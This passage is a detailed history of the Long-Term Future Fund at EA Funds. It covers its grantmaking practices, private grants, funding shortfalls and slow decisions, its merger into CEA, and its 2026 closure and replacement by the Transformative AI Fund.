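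Another commenter, Ian David Moss, thought these dangers were exaggerated because so many lobbyists, officials and politicians have a say in legislation that a small group with a bad idea will seldom get it passed. Bergal accepted that this made some of the harms unlikely, but said the projects she remembered rejecting had not promised much benefit either. She thought people worried about AI had few good proposals for governments. The critic answered that there were plenty, and that AI was not the only risk. The critic roughly estimated that AI was about three times as likely to cause a catastrophe as engineered diseases and unknown dangers, but that British policy work could address those other risks about six times as easily. If so, policy work on them would do about twice as much good as policy work on AI.

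Habryka was more sceptical than Bergal. He doubted that people could think clearly inside government and said he knew of almost no policy successes that had helped the long-term future. The critic had spent an hour answering his questions and took them as a sign of what the whole fund believed. But Bergal, who assigned applications to managers, rarely gave him policy projects. She had made an exception because she expected him and the critic to have a useful argument.

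The fund had not almost stopped backing policy work, as the critic claimed, although the critic was right that it held such work to a higher bar. The LTFF invited applications for "policy analysis, advocacy" on its web page, and an employee of EA Funds had advertised for policy projects as recently as December 2021. Applicants should have been told about the higher bar in both places, before they spent time on a proposal.

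### Applications at any time

Bergal thought her most important change was to replace the three application rounds a year with open applications. Gooen had suggested the idea, according to Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). From June 2021, anyone could apply at any time for $1,000 to $500,000, and sometimes more. EA Funds aimed to decide most applications within 21 days and all of them within 42.

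Her reason was that other funders had deadlines or supported a narrower range of work, so the LTFF would hear about good projects that no one else could fund in time. Josh Jacobson, a former grantee, said he knew people who had needed money when no round was open and had moved on to something less valuable.

Open applications were harder on managers with other jobs, who had to keep track of separate deadlines all year instead of setting aside a few busy weeks. EA Funds asked them for at least five hours a week, but they often worked less. They also stopped discussing most applications together. By 2023 one manager usually investigated an application alone and Bergal checked the result. She wrote that the fund had gone from a lively forum to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

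### Grants without public reports

Her other main change let applicants ask for their grants to stay private, which reduced what donors could see. Bergal and Vollmer (2021) announced it in November in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*. They said that asking would very rarely hurt the chances of an individual or a new organisation, though it might slightly hurt an established one. Several people had told Bergal that they weren't applying because of the reports. Some feared for their job prospects, and others might want money for mental health care without making it public. She wanted the LTFF to be the natural place for individuals to ask for money, and thought funding more of them was worth the loss of transparency.

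Donors objected. One suggested publishing totals for each kind of private grant, so that people who disapproved of paying for mental health care, for instance, could give elsewhere. Bergal liked the idea and promised to think about it. When another donor asked for an update in April 2022, Caleb Parikh, who had just taken over EA Funds, answered that private grants were referred to private funders and that EA Funds was mainly for people who trusted its managers' judgement. The actual policy was to refer a private grant elsewhere only if the managers were uncomfortable paying for it themselves. Parikh's second point surprised a reader who had seen Giving What We Can, which encourages charitable giving, recommend these funds to "most people".

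From January 2022 to April 2023, 11% of the money the managers recommended went to grants they did not report publicly. That is a modest share, and Bergal's case for privacy is convincing when the applicant is a student or someone in poor health. The managers could also have published the totals with little effort.

Reports on the other grants became shorter and later. The Long-Term Future Fund took more than eight months to publish its report on the end of 2021. Habryka, who had once written pages about a $30,000 grant, gave no reasons for one of $121,672 towards a doctorate in public policy. Before that report came out, an anonymous donor saw a balance of about $2.5 million and no report since the spring, and suspected that the fund had stopped making grants. Vollmer replied that it had made dozens. Bergal then stopped requiring detailed reports, and in October 2022 EA Funds opened a public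 database that gave each grant's recipient, purpose and amount but not the managers' reasoning. She had hoped that managers would still write about their decisions voluntarily, but later admitted that they were never going to without encouragement.

### More money and slower answers

Small donors could not pay for this growth. At the end of 2021 the LTFF received $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy and $1,417,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on existential risk. Bergal expected the LTFF to depend mainly on large funders from then on.

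| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Total awarded | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million |
| Share of applications funded | 16% | 30% |
| Mean grant | about $38,000 | about $35,000 |

The managers' approval rate almost doubled, which could mean that applicants had improved or that the managers had become less strict. In the spring of 2021, *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* attributed the fund's higher spending to better applications and changes in the salaries people asked for, and denied that standards had fallen. In 2023, Bergal still had no particular reason to think the grants had got worse, but this was only her impression, since nobody had repeated Sempere's review for the newer grants.

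Since the average grant was slightly smaller, the managers had to make far more decisions to give away the extra money. About 17 applications arrived each week. Five managers each working six hours a week would have had a combined total of less than two hours for each application, including time spent writing to applicants.

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the managers missed their target of deciding most cases within 21 days, and half of applicants waited 29 days or longer. The mean wait over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few people had waited a very long time. Bergal apologised and changed the application form to advise people with urgent requests to try other funders too.

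The collapse of FTX in November 2022 made things worse. The FTX Future Fund had been a large funder of the same kind of work, and when it disappeared, more people applied to the LTFF. Decisions also became harder because rejected applicants had fewer other funders to try. At least one manager, probably Kagan, was overwhelmed by the aftermath at her other organisation. Bergal thought the LTFF had been much less reliable in the eight months after the collapse.

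### Busy experts or people with more time

In the comments on Bergal's *Reflections*, Kagan wrote that the managers had a fair amount of power but little time, training or supervision. She said they therefore relied on their own contacts and on other people's opinions of applicants, and strangers from outside effective altruism were much less likely to get money. New organisations with large budgets took the longest to assess, so the managers tended to favour individuals or defer to Open Philanthropy's conclusions. Kagan did not come back because, after FTX, she was uncomfortable with moving money mostly within one social circle with so little oversight. She wanted the fund to hire people with more time, even if they knew less.

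The 2021 reports partly support what she said. Managers did fund people they didn't know, and Bergal phoned one of them, a doctoral student who wanted to model pandemics, before recommending $18,000. But when Hubinger gave $2,491 to a newcomer nobody on the team knew, it helped that Hubinger had some experience with the man's collaborator.

Bergal had already tried hiring managers she considered weaker, and found that it made more work for her. They sometimes wanted to reject an application she thought was excellent, or overlooked a serious problem. She couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she read the whole application herself and the queue grew. She also found it hard to recruit experts because she was not convinced that people doing good research should interrupt it to assess grants.

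A commenter suggested training junior managers to spot possible harms and having a senior colleague check only the riskier grants. Parikh had become less keen to hire people who only just met the standard, but he wanted more junior posts and more people to manage them, which was close to what Kagan had proposed. Bergal's bad experience was with part-time managers at a fund that, by Kagan's account, trained them very little, so it is weaker evidence of what full-time staff with proper support could have done.

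When Bergal announced in 2023 that she was stepping down, she listed the alternatives: a full-time chair, several senior managers to share the checking she did, a return to fixed rounds, or independent grantmakers who would each choose their own projects. She planned to spend her remaining time on hiring and leave any larger reorganisation to her successor.

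## Caleb Parikh's team and the closing of the fund, 2023–2026

Bergal was leaving partly because she also worked at Open Philanthropy, which she had joined in April 2021. Her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of Effective Ventures and regularly advised Parikh on running EA Funds. Open Philanthropy had also paid all of EA Funds' operating costs over the previous year. In August 2023 EA Funds announced that the two organisations would separate. Parikh would consult a different board member, and EA Funds was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy, so Bergal would give up the chair in October.

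Open Philanthropy's staff had proposed some of these steps earlier in the year. After the FTX Future Fund collapsed, many small projects depended on one large funder. Parikh thought people would disagree with Open Philanthropy more openly if someone else could pay them. Some of his own managers believed they should give Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight than he or its staff thought necessary. Open Philanthropy also wanted to protect its reputation from anything EA Funds might do.

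### The shortage of money

Open Philanthropy, which had provided 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022, replaced its fixed grants with a temporary match. For six months it would add $2 to every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5 million, so the match covered the first $1.75 million of donations. Under the old system, Open Philanthropy might have cut its own grant by a dollar for every dollar that others gave. It excluded the largest funders from the match because it didn't want the LTFF to replace one large funder with another.

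Zabel warned donors not to read the match as a strong endorsement. One commenter, Michael St. Jules, compared the match to the last large grant a foundation makes before leaving a field, and pointed out that Open Philanthropy had recently raised its standards for longtermist grants. He might have been right, but Open Philanthropy could have both wanted the fund to be independent and preferred to spend its money elsewhere.

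The managers thought they could spend $1 million a month on good projects, but expected only about $120,000 a month in donations, or $360,000 with the match. EA Funds first calculated that an extra $1.27 million from the public would close the gap over six months, but this overlooked the cap on the match. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, published at the end of August, Zhang and Parikh (2023) asked for about $2 million. Habryka called the next $1.3 million, including the match, one of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. Many participants in a training programme for AI safety researchers had applied for money to continue their work. But Habryka had reservations about the fund and was unsure it could make good use of more than about $2 million.

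Parikh guessed that $100 now was as useful as $140 in three months. A commenter, Tyler Maule, found this implausible and asked why the fund didn't pay people half their money at once and the rest when larger donors came forward. Daniel Eth, who had returned as a guest manager, replied that delayed payments would cause "a whole host of problems" but didn't name any. By mid-September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, and Zhang no longer considered it very short of money. Donors had used up the match by 21 December.

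### The search for a chair

In October, *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (Zhang, Parikh and Bergal, 2023) advertised a salary of $120,000 to $240,000 and a three-month trial. The new chair would set the strategy, raise money, manage the rest of the team and make the final decisions. The managers said they disagreed about strategy, including how far to concentrate on AI, how much to support independent researchers, and whether to oppose the big AI companies more directly. They also described an imaginary day in the job, in which the chair dealt with an urgent application while its investigator was on holiday and took a call from a donor at 10.30 at night.

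Zhang did not want to be chair. When he, Parikh and their colleagues took questions from the public in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, he said that the chair had to be reliable, which he doubted he was, and should know more about technical AI safety than he did. He attributed some of the fund's past problems to Bergal's uncertainty about whether her work there was worth more than her work at Open Philanthropy.

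The managers had assessed a first batch of candidates by 21 November, but they seem not to have appointed anyone. They had stopped considering applications by the time they published their next payout report in 2024. In December 2025 Ryan Carey, a frequent critic in the comments, asked what had happened and guessed from the website that they had decided not to hire anyone.

Parikh, the Project Lead of EA Funds, served as interim chair of the LTFF instead, although the 2024 report also called him "fund chair". Manifund, another donation platform, described the fund as "temporarily managed" by him. He was still in charge when the fund closed, almost three years after Bergal's planned departure.

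### The managers and their other jobs

| Manager | Main job | Time on the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | Running LessWrong and its parent organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure | 2018 until the closing |
| Caleb Parikh | Leading EA Funds | A manager by spring 2023, then interim chair |
| Linchuan Zhang | Researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, then employee of EA Funds | From early 2022, full-time by 2024 |
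| Thomas Larsen | Running the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group | By spring 2023, still listed around 2024 |
| Daniel Eth | Self-employed researcher on AI governance | Guest in 2021 and again by August 2023 |
| Lauro Langosco | Doctoral student in AI safety at Cambridge | From mid-2023 |
| Lawrence Chan | Researcher at ARC Evals, later METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities | From mid-2023 |
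| Clara Collier | Editor of the magazine *Asterisk* | From mid-2023 |
| Eli Lifland | Working at Sage, a forecasting organisation | Guest by 2024 |

Larsen had co-written *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* with Bergal, Zhang and others, including Matthew Graves, who was not on the team that autumn. In August 2023, Larsen, Eth, Langosco, Chan and Collier were all guest managers. The EA Funds team page, from about 2024, listed these five as ordinary managers and only Lifland as a guest, though the 2024 payout report still called Chan a guest. Bergal had become an advisor, as had Vollmer and two CEA employees. When EA Funds announced the fund's closing in 2026, it named only Habryka and Parikh from the old team.

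Apart from Parikh and Zhang, the managers had little time for the fund. Habryka estimated in September 2023 that the whole team did the work of about one and a half full-time employees. Bergal thought the fund should return to application rounds if it couldn't hire more full-time staff within a few months. According to informal notes on funders by Austin and others, the fund adopted a new system of rounds, and most managers volunteered about ten hours a month.

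### What they chose

The managers raised their standards at the end of 2022, when there was less money for longtermist work, and raised them several more times as their own balance ran down. They were strictest around September 2023. By the following spring, donations had let them return roughly to the standard of early 2023. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reported that the managers had approved 159 of 825 applications, or 19%, compared with 30% in the year to March 2023. They recommended $6.3 million in grants over the 11 months, a little over half of the $1 million a month they had hoped to spend, and paid out $5.4 million to 141 recipients.

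Zhang spent much of his time explaining these choices in public, which the managers had largely stopped doing under Bergal. He published one article on what the fund would buy with different amounts of money and another on hypothetical projects it would narrowly reject. One hypothetical applicant was a recent graduate of an elite university who wanted to spend 6–12 months on a project that a mentor liked but the managers didn't. Zhang also wrote about applications that had looked good until the managers learned something private and surprising about them. Donors could learn more from these articles than from a list of successful grants, because the articles showed what the managers would and wouldn't fund.

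One potential donor was willing to give $300,000–400,000 but feared that AI safety work was actually speeding up AI development. Several managers replied, and Zhang later summarised their answers as saying they couldn't offer strong assurances. The managers faced this problem when they gave $40,000 to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to turn research on steering language models into academic papers. Better steering might make AI safer, but it might also make AI more profitable and so speed up its development. Zhang guessed that they had made the right decision.

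The managers still let one manager's enthusiasm outweigh others' doubts. They voted to give $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintained about 15 websites and other projects for people interested in AI safety. The manager who investigated the grant strongly supported it, but two others who looked closely thought it fell short. They worried that the group was doing too many things and that weak websites would give newcomers a poor opinion of the field. Zhang explained that the managers, like Habryka in 2019, preferred a project that excited one of them to one that everyone mildly liked, as long as the others were fairly neutral. That explanation does not fully fit this grant, since two managers were critical of it.

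The managers also kept funding people they already trusted. Robert Miles, whose AI safety videos had been one of the fund's early successes, received another $121,575 although he had released no videos for a year. Logan Smith had received $40,000 every six months for two years, and his team published a method for finding human-interpretable concepts inside a language model. Zhang, who said he was no expert, considered it one of the most meaningful advances in AI safety of 2023. He also reported that a senior researcher strongly disagreed and thought similar work by Anthropic was much more valuable. The managers then became stricter about such research because other funders had started to support it.

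They still had no specialist in biosecurity. When Zhang investigated a $17,000 grant for work on the dangers of new biotechnology, he asked an academic and another researcher for their opinions and relied on them more than he would have liked. The recipient wanted to remain anonymous, and Zhang had become slightly less willing to allow this. He suspected that some people asked for privacy just because having their funding made public was a nuisance. At least one colleague disagreed.

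### Complaints and an outside evaluation

In September 2023 applicants were still waiting about two months on average for a decision. Carey pointed out that the website promised decisions within eight weeks. He wrote that if the managers couldn't get the basics right, people who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere. Zhang thought the criticism was fair, but Parikh didn't, because he had heard similar complaints about every comparable funder. A commenter with non-profit fundraising experience guessed that two months was faster than 80% of foundations. Habryka said the number of grants had grown about fivefold in a year or two, and a reader replied that this was enough time to adapt.

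The comparison with other foundations defends the fund's speed well but does little to justify the promise on its website. People had made plans around that promise, and the managers knew they often broke it. One commenter on the August announcement said that their experience with EA Funds had contributed significantly to a decision to shut down a project called AI Safety Support.

Giving What We Can was more favourable. For *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, its researchers agreed with each fund on the questions that would settle whether to recommend it, investigated those questions and asked the fund to comment. They concluded that the LTFF had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of use for more money, and they knew of no clearly better way to donate towards reducing global catastrophic risks. They therefore recommended it, together with a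 similar fund at Longview Philanthropy, and split the money in their own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between the two.

Giving What We Can's evaluators wanted the managers to record better and more varied reasons for their grants, and to answer applicants faster. They blamed both problems on the growth in applications. The evaluation took about ten working days per organisation, including planning and correspondence, and its main findings concerned how the managers chose grants rather than what the grants had achieved. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* included a plan to examine the LTFF again, but Giving What We Can was still relying on its 2023 verdict when the fund closed.

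### Back to CEA

In November 2023 the trustees of Effective Ventures UK (2024) decided to turn all of the charity's projects, including EA Funds and CEA, into independent organisations and eventually wind the charity down. In 2025, EA Funds and CEA, which had been one project until 2020, announced that they would leave together as a single organisation called CEA, with a target date of 1 July.

EA Funds had two full-time employees to handle more than $10 million a year, in several countries and under complicated rules. CEA was building a team of lawyers, accountants and administrators who could help. The managers would still recommend grants, and CEA would check them much as Effective Ventures had. CEA's leaders acknowledged that the arrangement concentrated power over funding, and that grantmakers inside CEA might favour its interests over those of competing projects. They promised to welcome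 criticism and other funders, but this would do little for an applicant the managers had treated unfairly.

The move also led EA Funds to stop processing new grants in June and July 2025, and applicants who missed a deadline on 9 May had to wait until at least August. That December, Carey asked whether the fund had given away only $750,000 during the year. The actual total may have been higher, since the public database omitted private grants and listed the others late. The managers still had about $3.7 million when they closed the fund the next summer, so a lack of money was not limiting their grantmaking by then.

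### Why the managers stopped

On 11 August 2026, Parikh announced in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and the other managers were stepping back. Since 2017 the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. He said that few others had funded AI safety when the fund began, but several now made many grants for technical research, policy and career changes. Funders were also working out how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies.

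Parikh thought the field needed people who could notice important, overlooked ideas and act on them quickly, more than it needed extra people to read applications. He thought full-time grantmakers were badly placed to do this because they spent too little time on research or running organisations. The LTFF had relied on part-time grantmakers who did such work for most of the week, but they now had other projects that seemed more valuable than grantmaking. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform for distributing grants.

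The other reason was that Parikh didn't want to work under CEA's caution, though he thought it reasonable. He was often most excited about legally awkward grants, such as those to individuals, to companies, or for work close to politics, and some of these could have embarrassed CEA or effective altruism. They took up a disproportionate amount of time, and he had begun to consider only grants that CEA could easily handle. Similar problems had come up before. CEA refused two of the managers' recommendations in 2019, and Zhang complained in 2023 about lawyers at Effective Ventures reviewing his posts.

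The managers' own preferences explain the closing better than the arrival of other funders does. EA Funds had lost the people who were doing the work, but it did not think the work was finished. On the same day as the closing, it launched the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) to make the same kinds of small, early grants, and argued that this work needed many more funders.

EA Funds chose not to give the new team the old name. Parikh thought that the LTFF's record reflected the judgement of particular people, and that newcomers should not inherit a reputation, good or bad, that they hadn't earned. Donors had also trusted those people with their money. In 2025, EA Funds and CEA had said they might rename a fund if its staff changed greatly, and they thought this was most likely to happen with the LTFF.

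### The remaining money

The managers kept control of about three-quarters of the balance, or $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other longtermist projects. They gave the remaining $0.9 million to TAIF so it could start making grants before raising any money.

Most of the managers' share was to go through Lightcone Commons. Evaluators there rank projects by priority, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. If several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if one funder is distributing $3 million and another $1 million, and both want to support a $40,000 project, the first pays $30,000 and the second $10,000. Lightcone expected to distribute $15–25 million in the first round. The other funders included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had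 paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

Habryka was therefore a manager of the fund that supplied the money and the founder of the platform that received it. Lightcone waived its 5% fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter approved but thought it a bigger problem that the managers and Lightcone's staff might favour friends and former colleagues among the applicants. The commenter considered such conflicts unavoidable in a small field, and acceptable if people acknowledged them. Even without the fees, Habryka benefited because the LTFF's money helped his platform get started. Parikh listed this help among the plan's advantages.

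Giving What We Can said in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that the managers intended to distribute the last of the money in late 2026. It would still send the managers a share of donations received before October, because it believed they had time to spend that share well.

### The full-time successors

By contrast, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs TAIF full-time, and EA Funds advertised for a full-time programme officer to join him. Loïc Watine, the director of EA Funds since January 2026, is also on the team, and Parikh advises it. EA Funds credited the recent success of its Animal Welfare Fund mainly to the chair's decision to work full-time and hire a strong team. Parikh agreed that dedicated staff were better at getting through many small applications, but doubted they would develop the deepest understanding of the field.

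The new managers accept applications at any time and expect most grants to be below $150,000. They fund work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only where it involves AI. They plan to publish reports every quarter and to include private grants in the totals, as a donor had asked Bergal to do in 2021. They have declined to promise a response time until they know they can meet it.

Giving What We Can declined to extend its approval of the LTFF to the new team. In *Effective Altruism Funds*, it called the old managers' gift to TAIF a positive signal, since they could have granted the money themselves. The signal is weak because Parikh was about to become TAIF's advisor. Giving What We Can expects to evaluate the fund in early 2027, and EA Funds promised donors a first report by the end of 2026.
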